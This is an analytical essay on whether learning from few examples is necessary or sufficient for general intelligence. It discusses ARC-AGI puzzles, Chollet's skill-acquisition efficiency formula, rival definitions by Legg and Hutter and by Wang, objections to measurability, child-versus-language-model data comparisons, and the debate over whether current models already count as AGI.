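# Is learning new tasks from few examples necessary or sufficient for general intelligence?

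## The terms of the question

Few-shot learning is the ability to learn a new task from a few examples. People do this all the time, and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can too. Researchers disagree about how it relates to general intelligence, which in its broadest sense is competence across a wide range of tasks. Some treat few-shot learning as the core of general intelligence or a condition for it, while others count it as one ability among several. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from using the same words in different senses.

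One puzzle comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the manual for two benchmarks in a series that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The solver sees three pairs of two-by-two grids. In the first pair, the input grid has one coloured cell at the top left and three empty cells, and the output grid has all four cells in that colour. In the second pair, the coloured cell is at the bottom left and has a different colour, which again fills the whole output grid. The third pair looks the same in yet another colour. The solver then sees a fourth input grid, with one coloured cell at the bottom right in a new colour, and has to draw the missing output.

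Almost anyone will fill the whole grid with the new colour, but the three examples also fit other rules. The rule might cover only the three colours shown, or it might treat a coloured cell at the bottom right differently, since no example has one there. People dismiss these other rules without noticing, because they already have expectations about what a sensible rule looks like. Such expectations are part of a learner's priors, the knowledge and assumptions it has before it meets the task.

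Real ARC-AGI puzzles are harder but have the same form. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the solver typically gets three demonstration pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and has two attempts at each test grid. An attempt fails if even one cell is wrong or the grid is the wrong size. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) includes an invented example in which the background cells that a blue object encloses turn yellow, a stray red cell stays as it is, and the test object has a new size and shape. In *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a real puzzle in which L-shaped objects become blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size or rotation. The designers intend the puzzles to require only "core knowledge", such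 as the notion of an object, counting and simple geometry, which children typically have before the age of four. Versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark share this static format, while version 3 consists of interactive games. Version 2 tends to combine several rules in one puzzle, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with about 30 for one from version 1.

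Transfer learning is the use of earlier learning to do better on a new task. People who have spent years sorting and drawing things use transfer when they apply their sense of shape and colour to the grids. Few-shot learning means learning the new task from a handful of examples or a short period of interaction, such as the first minutes with an unfamiliar game. Transfer is often slow. A violinist who takes up the viola starts with a large advantage but may still practise for a year. Few-shot learning almost always needs something beyond the examples, because three examples fit more than one rule. The debate about general intelligence concerns transfer from few examples, called "few-shot learning" for short.

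### Ways of learning from a few examples

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts the demonstration pairs and the test grid into the model's input, and the model produces an answer. Because the weights stay the same, the model retains nothing from the examples once they are removed from the input.

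Chollet once thought that chatbots learned nothing while answering, because they were "basically frozen at inference time", as the ARC Prize guide quotes him. By contrast, in December 2024 he described o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as a system capable of adapting to tasks it had never encountered. Mitchell quotes this description in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* As far as outsiders could tell, o3's weights stayed fixed throughout the test. It seems simplest to judge learning by results. If the examples make the model better at the new task, it has learned the task for as long as the examples stay in view. Some researchers also require the learning to last. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and argue that robust behaviour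 requires keeping new skills over time.

The second method, test-time training, changes the model's weights. Before the model attempts a puzzle, engineers train it further on that puzzle's demonstration pairs, producing a separate variant of the model for each puzzle. Three pairs are too few to train on, so the engineers first create more, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping the colours.

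Meta-learning happens earlier, when the learner trains on many tasks so that it will learn new ones faster, much as a person who does a crossword every day gets better at crosswords she has never seen. Entrants in the 2024 ARC Prize competition could use 400,000 extra puzzles in the style of the benchmark, and a program that generates endless variants of the 400 public training puzzles. A model prepared this way must still take in the new puzzle's examples, either through its input or by updating its weights. The strongest entries that trained at test time had also prepared this way.

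### Doing and learning

General intelligence is harder to define than few-shot learning. Most recent definitions are of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal, grades systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by the range of non-physical tasks on which they perform that well.

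Some definitions focus on learning. Murray Shanahan wrote in a 2015 book that AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that learns as efficiently as people do, following Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues want a system that can adapt until it exceeds people at any task people do, and they would measure it by how fast it adapts. They do not call this system "general", because they do not think human intelligence is general either.

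Suppose two people apply for an office job. One already does every task well but cannot learn new ones. The other cannot do any of the tasks today but would master each within a week. Defining general intelligence as the ability to do tasks favours the first applicant, while defining it as the ability to learn them favours the second.

In practice, the two kinds of definition overlap. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the tasks that a general system must perform, and call it a key prerequisite for generality, so a system that cannot learn would fail by their standard too. An AGI definition from the early 2000s, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, required both solving a variety of complex problems and learning to solve new ones unknown when the system was created. These definitions don't limit how many examples a system may use. A system that needed ten thousand examples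 of every new task could satisfy Shanahan's wording, for instance. The amount of data matters only when the definition includes efficiency or speed, as those of ARC Prize and of Goldfeder and colleagues do. Showing that general intelligence requires learning is therefore not enough to show that it requires few-shot learning.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under several families of definition, the claim that generative AI was already AGI because it outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based family supported the claim; the skill-acquisition family did not. One person did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The companies have not clarified the definition since.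 *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone without offering a new definition.

### Necessary, sufficient, component

A condition is necessary for something if the thing never occurs without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the thing. Neither implies the other. Oxygen is necessary for a kitchen fire, but its presence doesn't start one. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet an open pavement, though a hose can also wet it.

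A whole may depend heavily or only slightly on any one of its components. An engine and a radio are both components of a car, but the car needs only the engine to drive. Burnell and colleagues treat general intelligence as made up of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and learning. They sort learning by kind (by watching others, by reward, by practice), with no separate entry for learning from few examples. They expect a system with a marked weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people manage. If they are right, all ten are closer to engines than to radios, at least for a system that is to match the breadth of human ability. They concede, however, that researchers have yet to establish how each weakness affects actual work.

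"Necessary" can mean conceptually necessary or practically necessary. Having been married is conceptually necessary for being a widow, because it is part of what the word means. Lifts are practically necessary for a forty-storey office tower, because it would be unusable without them, even though they aren't part of its definition. In AI, Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of what AGI has to do, so having a body is not part of their concept. But they allow that a system might need to act in the physical world to build up the knowledge that some purely mental tasks require. A body would then be practically necessary, at least on some paths to AGI, but not conceptually necessary.

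One coherent imagined case, however outlandish, is enough to refute a claim of conceptual necessity, but refuting a claim of practical necessity takes a working system without the supposedly necessary ability, or a good argument that engineers could build one. Which kind of necessity could apply to few-shot learning depends on the definition of general intelligence. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as learning about as efficiently as people do, which makes such learning conceptually necessary. Under OpenAI's charter, it can be necessary only in the practical sense, if no system that engineers could build would outperform people at most paid work without it.

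Few-shot learning could also be necessary for acquiring general intelligence or for keeping it. It might be needed only at first, as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only until the last stone is in place. Or a system might acquire its abilities without few-shot learning, through slow training on vast amounts of data, and need it only later, when new software, regulations and kinds of work appear that its training did not cover. How much it would then need few-shot learning depends on how fast the tasks change and whether its developers keep retraining it.

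### How few, over what scope, compared with whom

Morris and colleagues remark that definitions built on human performance leave open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Claims about few-shot learning leave open the same two questions, as well as how many examples count as few. A stricter answer to any of the three makes the ability more demanding, and therefore more likely to be sufficient for general intelligence but less likely to be necessary for it.

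Whether few-shot learning is necessary for general intelligence depends partly on what "few" means. A trainee radiologist may look at hundreds of scans before she can read them reliably. If "few" means three, she is not a few-shot learner of radiology, yet nobody would deny that she has general intelligence. If it means "far fewer than a machine trained from scratch would need", she probably qualifies, and few-shot learning could still be necessary. It is also unclear which examples to count. Mitchell liked the ARC-AGI puzzles because a solver was supposed to need no training on the domain and only a few demonstrations per puzzle. She complained that the leading entries of 2024 broke both assumptions by training on large sets of similar puzzles and artificially multiplying the demonstrations at test time. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The count is about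 three examples if it covers only the puzzle at hand, but hundreds or hundreds of thousands if it includes the preparation. People also come prepared, after a childhood spent around objects, which is why ARC Prize separates the prior knowledge a learner brings to a task from the experience it gains on it.

Scope, the range of tasks over which someone claims or measures the ability, matters at least as much. A program that could learn every grid puzzle from three example pairs, but nothing else, would be an excellent few-shot learner over a tiny scope, and plainly not generally intelligent. Chollet himself has said that ARC-AGI is not an acid test for AGI. At the other extreme, the scope could be every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that no finite system could learn all of these from few examples, citing in part a mathematical result that no single learning method works best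 on every problem. If general intelligence required that much, people would not have it. Serious claims use scopes in between, such as "anything humans can do" or "anything important that humans can do", and are hard to assess until someone specifies the tasks.

"Human level" can mean several things even on one benchmark. For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept those that at least two people could solve. A panel of people therefore scores 100 per cent by construction, although on average only 75 per cent of individual attempts at a puzzle succeeded. On version 1, two early testers scored 97 and 98 per cent. Other proposals use different comparison groups. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who already have the skill in question, and Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have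 finished secondary school. Ordinary adults do not solve every version 2 puzzle, so if they count as generally intelligent, solving every one cannot be necessary for general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the comparison with humans. They point out that Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player but weak compared with ordinary software, and that human few-shot learning might look just as modest on a scale that did not start from people.

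## Intelligence defined as efficiency at learning new skills

Comparing a machine with a person on a test doesn't show how much help each had beforehand. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which ARC Prize follows, takes that help into account. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that AI researchers had spent decades measuring skill, such as how well a program plays chess, when they should have measured how much knowledge and practice a system needs to gain a skill.

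### How developers buy skill

People who play chess well have shown that they can learn, because nobody is born knowing the game, and they can probably learn many other things too. But a program can play superb chess without any general ability to plan, evaluate or learn. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on knowledge its engineers had built in. Early AI researchers had expected chess-playing machines to have general abilities, as people do. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell thought a chess program would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, since human players use all of these.

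Chollet calls this buying skill with priors. In his simplest example, an engineer solves one IQ test item and writes a program that outputs the answer. The program only stores the result of the engineer's intelligence.

Developers can also increase a program's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet describes a program that keeps a table of every situation it has encountered, each with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. It can barely handle anything outside its table. Yet a video game can supply unlimited training data, and with enough of it the table becomes so dense that the program plays very well, without getting any better at handling a changed game.

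In 2019 Chollet thought that existing deep learning systems came close to being such tables. His argument doesn't depend on that judgement, because the possibility of a skilled table is enough to show that skill doesn't require intelligence. The argument is strongest against tests of a single task that the developer knows in advance. Someone who defines general intelligence by performance, as OpenAI's charter does, could answer that nobody will fill a table with most of the world's paid work. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure for anyone who wants only the task done as specified, but he thinks it fails when a system must cope with situations its makers did not plan for.

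### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. His formal version attributes intelligence to the system that learns and skill to what it produces, which he calls a skill program. The system trains on a task and outputs a fixed skill program, and a test measures how well that program handles new situations. On a grid puzzle, the system studies the demonstration pairs, and the skill program is the rule it arrives at.

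For a system $S$ that has to reach a set level of skill on each task, Chollet's formula, in slightly shortened notation, is:

$$I_S = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \Big( \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T} P_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \Big)$$

The central fraction divides generalisation difficulty ($GD$) by the sum of priors ($P_T$) and experience ($E$). All three are defined using algorithmic complexity, written $H$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string of bits. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop can print them, whereas a million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list. $H(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$ as input. $Sol$ is the shortest skill program that does task $T$ at the required level.

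Priors are the share of this solution that the system already contains before training, when its state is $S_0$:

$$P_T = 1 - \frac{H(Sol \mid S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, and would still take 900 bits given the untrained system, the priors are 0.1. Only relevant knowledge counts, so knowing Roman history adds almost nothing to a system's priors on a grid puzzle.

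Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, again as a share of the solution:

$$E_{T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \big( H(Sol \mid S_t) - H(Sol \mid S_t, data_t) \big)$$

Each step $t$ adds to the system's experience the amount by which the latest data could have reduced what the system, in state $S_t$, still has to learn. Data it has already absorbed adds nothing. In a hundred-step course, a fast learner who understands the material after ten steps accumulates ten steps of experience, while a slow learner who needs every step accumulates a hundred.

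Generalisation difficulty concerns the gap between training and test. $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, and the difficulty is the share of the real solution still missing when one has both that program and the untrained system:

$$GD_{T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

(Chollet describes this in words as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the formula.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program that labels points above zero "true" and all others "false" fits both, but it gets the test point wrong, which is −0.1 and labeled "true". A longer program that remembers both training points and copies the label of the nearer one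 gets it right.

The remaining terms combine these fractions. The threshold $\theta_T$ is the skill required at a task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. A curriculum, $C$, is one possible course of training, and $P_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only $Cur_T$, the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that often fails to reach it scores lower. $Avg$ then averages over all the tasks in the scope. A second version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the best level the system can reach. Chollet summarizes the measure as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills".

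### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. System A starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.8/0.4 = 2.0. System B starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 1.0, which gives 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. On Chollet's measure, A is four times as intelligent as B on this task, although both would score the same on a test of skill.

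The example leaves out the threshold and the task's value, which are the same for both systems and would not change their order. It also leaves out the other tasks in the scope and the chance that training fails. If A reached the required skill in only one in five possible courses of training, and B always reached it, A's score would drop to 0.4, below B's.

Giving both systems the same generalisation difficulty is also a simplification, and is inconsistent with the exact definitions. Difficulty is the part of the solution missing from the system's priors and the training solution combined, so it can't exceed the part missing from the priors alone. B starts with 0.6 of the solution, so its difficulty is at most 0.4 and its score at most 0.25, an eighth of A's. Priors therefore lower a score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the numerator. B also learns slowly, since the training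 data had to supply 1.0 of experience, two and a half times the 0.4 of the solution it lacked.

### Few-shot learning by definition

If two systems have the same priors and must reach the same level of skill on the same tasks, the one that needs less experience on average is more intelligent. Chollet recommends comparing systems this way, which amounts to measuring few-shot learning over a broad scope.

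Chollet's definition goes further than saying that intelligence requires few-shot learning. It roughly equates the two, much as running fast is the same thing as covering ground quickly. Few-shot learning ability comes in degrees, with no threshold at which a system becomes intelligent, and Chollet describes general intelligence as a spectrum too.

The two ideas still differ. The formula measures information, while "few-shot" usually refers to the number of examples, and one long chess game may contain more information than a hundred nearly identical photographs. The formula also gives less credit for learning that earlier knowledge made easy. A woman who has played a similar card game all her life gets less credit for learning a new one from a single demonstration than a newcomer who does the same. Few-shot learning in the ordinary sense largely consists of using earlier knowledge well,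 but in such cases the formula counts much of that knowledge against the learner.

Under Chollet's definition, learning from few examples can count for almost nothing if the generalisation difficulty is low. In one small puzzle, a single coloured cell spreads to fill the whole grid. The shortest program that handles the three demonstrations very probably handles the fourth grid as well, so the difficulty is close to zero and solving the puzzle adds almost nothing to anyone's score. Chollet intends this, because he wants to reward preparation for the unexpected, and he says that finding the simplest rule to fit the data is not intelligence. But most people would call the puzzle a fair, if easy, case of learning from three examples.

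A system that could already do everything would also score close to zero, like the job applicant who performs every task well but cannot learn a new one. Anyone who would hire that applicant has a reason to reject the definition. Chollet offers it as a useful target for research, not as the only correct definition, so although few-shot learning is necessary for intelligence in his sense, it may not be necessary in other senses.

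### Reward and adaptation as alternatives

The best-known earlier formula comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, $\pi$, takes actions in an environment, $\mu$, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. The agent's intelligence is its expected total reward, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$, summed over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1:

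$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$K(\mu)$ is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the same notion as Chollet's $H$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets reward in chess and almost nowhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it gets a little reward in a vast number of environments.

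Legg and Hutter thus agree with Chollet that narrow skill isn't intelligence. They also write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. However, their formula does not penalize agents for priors or experience, so an agent that starts with the right knowledge collects more reward. Fast learning still helps, because no agent can know in advance which environment it is in, and some environments give most of their reward early. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward by alternating between two actions, and the reward halves every round. An agent that discovers this pattern after ten rounds has missed more than 99 per cent of the available reward. In practice, an agent therefore needs few-shot learning to score highly in many environments, though the score does not measure that ability itself.

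The two definitions also differ on simplicity and scope. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring the simplest explanation. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a longer formula also fits and gives 58. By Chollet's measure, this question has almost no generalisation difficulty, like the puzzle with the spreading colour. Legg and Hutter also average over all computable environments, whereas Chollet wants a scope of tasks that matter to people, because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

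In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to the environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that the system has limited memory and speed, that tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that they can be about anything. Wang considers a fixed ability, like an animal's instinct or an ordinary computer program, the opposite of intelligence, though he accepts that instinct may work better in a world that never changes.

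Wang's definition counts the attempt to use past experience, whether or not it succeeds. A system might hear ten sentences of an unknown language, apply everything it knows about languages, and get the eleventh wrong because this language breaks the usual patterns. That system has adapted in Wang's sense, but it scores nothing for the task on Chollet's formula unless some course of training brings it up to the required skill, and it scores little on Legg and Hutter's. Wang's definition therefore requires learning from limited evidence but doesn't require the learning to work well. A published response, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), argues that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, which would bring the definition closer to how people speak of intelligent animals and human experts. That seems right for the present question, since few-shot learning that reliably fails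 can hardly be called an ability.

### Whether anyone can measure it

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician and computer scientist Yuri Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unsound. He points out that algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes every program length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore, but that amount can greatly change a ratio. Suppose the numerator of the generalisation-difficulty fraction is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both programs are a million bits longer, the fraction is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the easiest possible to nearly the hardest.

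Gurevich accepts that fixing one language would remove this problem, provided the language has little useful information built in. Legg and Hutter had already noted that the constant is small for reasonable choices of language. But rules for grid puzzles can be short programs, and even a small constant may change the ratio between two short program lengths.

Gurevich also objects that nobody can compute algorithmic complexity, and this is harder to answer. No program can find the shortest description of every string, or even estimate its length to within a fixed number of bits. Compression software gives an upper limit, since a file that shrinks to 500 bits has a description of about that length, but no general method shows how much shorter the best description is. The numbers 0.1 and 0.3 for system A were assumed, and no one could have measured them exactly.

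The best reply is that two systems can be compared without calculating any algorithmic complexity. Chollet himself speaks only of a computable approximation to his formula. For practical tests, he advises choosing systems with similar priors, fixing the tasks and the required skill, and measuring how much experience each system needs. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) constructs an approximate version for testing real agents. Gurevich allows that Chollet can use algorithmic information theory as inspiration, as other researchers usually do.

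This reply keeps the definition useful as a guide to designing tests, but it works only for systems that start with similar knowledge. A person and a large language model, the pair people most want to compare, do not. Ranking them would require knowing how much experience is equivalent to a given amount of prior knowledge. The formula expresses both as shares of the solution and adds them together, but nobody can compute those shares.

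The choice of scope is another obstacle. Suppose one system scores 2.0 on visual puzzles and 0.2 on learning languages, while another scores 0.5 and 1.0. The first system leads by 1.1 to 0.75 if both kinds of task have equal value, but the second leads by 1.75 to 1.3 if learning languages is worth three times as much. Chollet accepts that such values are subjective. He compares general intelligence with physical fitness, which is a real and useful notion but reflects what human bodies can do, and would look very different to a deep-sea creature.

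Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to equating intelligence with learning efficiency because learning curves can cross. Student A may learn the first 90 per cent of a subject quickly and then slow down, while student B starts slowly but masters the rest sooner. Chollet's fixed threshold settles each comparison, but a different threshold can reverse the ranking, so the evaluator must also choose the threshold. Chen also argues that the definition would make today's AI far more intelligent than people, because it can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. This objection does not apply to Chollet's version, which measures efficiency by information rather than time. Chollet mentions efficiency in time, energy and computing power as possible additions.

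Another of Chen's objections is stronger. If children learn better than adults, as many studies suggest, the definition implies that human intelligence declines with age, which is not how people normally use the word. Chollet's formula may make the problem worse, because it counts an adult's extra knowledge as priors. A defender could accept that the ability to learn declines and say that adults make up for it in skill. That answer is consistent, but it shows how far the definition departs from ordinary usage, which treats an experienced surgeon's judgement as part of her intelligence.

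### What counts as experience

A language model that solves a new puzzle from three demonstrations has already trained on an enormous amount of text. It can look like a remarkable few-shot learner or an extremely slow one, depending on whether that text counts and what it counts as.

Chollet's formalism starts counting experience when training on the task begins and, for simplicity, assumes that the system carries nothing over from one task to the next. If counting starts when the puzzle appears, everything the model learned from its training text is part of its priors, whose value can never exceed 1 because a system cannot know more than the whole solution. If counting starts with the untrained network, the text is experience, which has no upper limit for a slow learner that needs many repetitions. The same model can therefore get very different scores under the same formula.

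The number of words people encounter as they grow up is roughly known. A child has heard at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for people of college age.

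Language models take in far more words than people do. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts the training text of many current large models at between one and ten trillion words. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese model of that name was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and at the usual rate of 1.3 tokens per word this comes to about 12 trillion words. That is roughly 120,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard and read, and 34,000 times as many as a college student has.

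These ratios are an imperfect comparison, because the model and the child end up with different skills. The model was trained on text about law, medicine and programming in many languages. Chollet's rule is to compare systems at the same level of skill, and *Reading Without a Reader* comes closer to this by testing grammar in a small model. After about 230 billion words, some 2,300 times the 13-year-old's total, the model picked the grammatical sentence a modest 74 per cent of the time on a test where guessing gives about half. The inputs still differ in kind, because children look, touch and talk back while they hear words, and the model was trained only on text.

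The difference in input may explain part of the gap. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six months and three years. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. A transcript probably teaches a model less about cups and dogs than a child learns by handling them. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested whether the way adults speak to children makes language easy to learn, and found that such speech was not uniquely good training material. They concluded that children's advantage probably comes from more efficient learning rather than better data.

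Children also become more efficient at learning words as they get older. Frank analysed vocabulary records for 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his statistical model, a child's odds of using a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to some power. If each word a child hears counted equally at any age, the power would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimated powers were between about 10.6 and 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. For small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the power stayed near 1. The children's figures come from parents' reports and a fitted curve, so they describe the acceleration but don't show its cause.

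A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. The preschooler is an excellent few-shot learner if we count only the zoo visit, but learning "ibex" also drew on tens of millions of words and several years of looking at animals. People are therefore hard to score for the same reason language models are: it is unclear how much earlier experience to count.

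### Evolution and pretraining

Children may also benefit from innate knowledge. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists existing conceptual knowledge among the possible explanations of the gap, along with the use of several senses and the social nature of children's input. If some of that knowledge is innate, evolution gave people a kind of pretraining, and leaving it out of the comparison would overstate how efficiently they learn.

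Evolution and pretraining are similar in that both shape a learner before it meets its task, and both draw on far more trials than any individual life contains. But they pass on very different amounts of detail. Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel, which can record only what affected survival and stayed true for a very long time. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which could hold less than a gigabyte of information, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The language model Kimi K2 has a trillion adjustable numbers. Pretraining supplies specific knowledge that babies don't inherit, such as the French for "bread" and the rules of chess.

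Pretraining and evolution also work differently. Wang excludes evolution from intelligence because changes in a species arise without regard to experience, and selection keeps the useful ones only afterwards. In pretraining, each adjustment to the model responds to text the model has just processed. By Wang's test, pretraining looks more like learning during a very long childhood than like evolution.

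Even a small innate endowment can help a great deal, particularly if it includes a good way of learning. Chollet thinks that innate learning strategies should not count against people, because they are part of the intelligence being tested. He would control only for innate knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that objects persist. Consistency requires treating machines the same way. If pretraining has given a model a general method for learning from examples in its input, that method is part of the model's intelligence, and only the facts it absorbed should count against it. Chollet admits that the line between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective, and nobody knows where to draw it in a trained network.

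Whether people or language models rank as more efficient learners depends on when one starts counting their experience. If counting starts when a new task appears, a person and a model that both succeed after the same three examples have used the same experience, and their ranking depends on priors that nobody can measure. If it starts at birth for people and on the first day of training for models, people are far more efficient at learning language. Including evolution in the human total makes little difference if one counts only the information it left in a newborn. If one counts every life that contributed, the human total becomes so large that the model may rank as more efficient.

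That last result counts evolution for people but not for language models, which also benefit from it because people wrote the text they learn from and designed their networks. Adding the same enormous amount to both totals leaves people ahead, but by so small a proportion that the ranking means very little. Counting from birth is more informative for comparing ways of learning, and counting from the start of the task is more useful to an employer who wants to know whether a system will cope with next month's software.

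## The argument that few-shot learning is necessary

An employer who wants a system to cope with next month's software has a practical reason to prefer a fast learner. A much stronger claim is that a system without few-shot learning could not be generally intelligent at all. The case for it has three premises:

1. A generally intelligent system must handle tasks that nobody prepared it for.
2. These tasks are too many, or too new, for training to cover.
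3. For many of them, the system can get only a few examples in time.

It would follow that a generally intelligent system must be able to learn from few examples. Chollet's definition of intelligence already implies this. The argument is meant for people who don't accept that definition, including those who define general intelligence by what a system can do, because it starts from what such a system would have to deal with in the world.

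### Tasks that nobody prepared it for

The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" supports the idea that general intelligence has to extend to unfamiliar tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that researchers introduced the term to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and never thought success on a fixed set of tests was enough.

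They were replying to four researchers at the University of California San Diego, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current language models are already generally intelligent. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can (quoted by a reader in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous). We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines the same way.

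Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was judged human 73 per cent of the time in a test, more often than the actual humans were. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The four researchers think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than anyone asks of a person.

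They also discuss the objection that children learn concepts from few examples, whereas language models need vastly more data. They answer that less efficient learning need not mean less intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took one year.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors, who include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reply that this confuses performance on well-known tasks with intelligence. Developers can train models on a benchmark's own questions or on close imitations, and the scores are then weak evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar situations. The same behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to sort photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but that doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. In another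 study, people and language models often rated news sources the same way, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models stayed confident. Part of the reply has aged badly, especially its dismissal of AI proofs of open mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques, but its point about what test scores can prove doesn't depend on that part.

The chess comparison is weaker than it seems because it is about skills that a system already has, while the premise is about skills that it doesn't have yet. Chess has had the same rules for centuries, so how long a master took to learn the game no longer matters. If a tournament changed the rules, a master who had learned chess in a year would probably adapt sooner than one who had taken longer.

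I doubt, though, that Chen and colleagues can reject the premise, or need to.

 

Anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to do the cognitive tasks that humans do already includes learning unfamiliar tasks, such as a colleague's card game or a new filing system. Current models also learn from examples in their input, so even if they are generally intelligent, they don't show that general intelligence is possible without few-shot learning. At most, they show that a system can become generally intelligent even if its training takes a lot of data.

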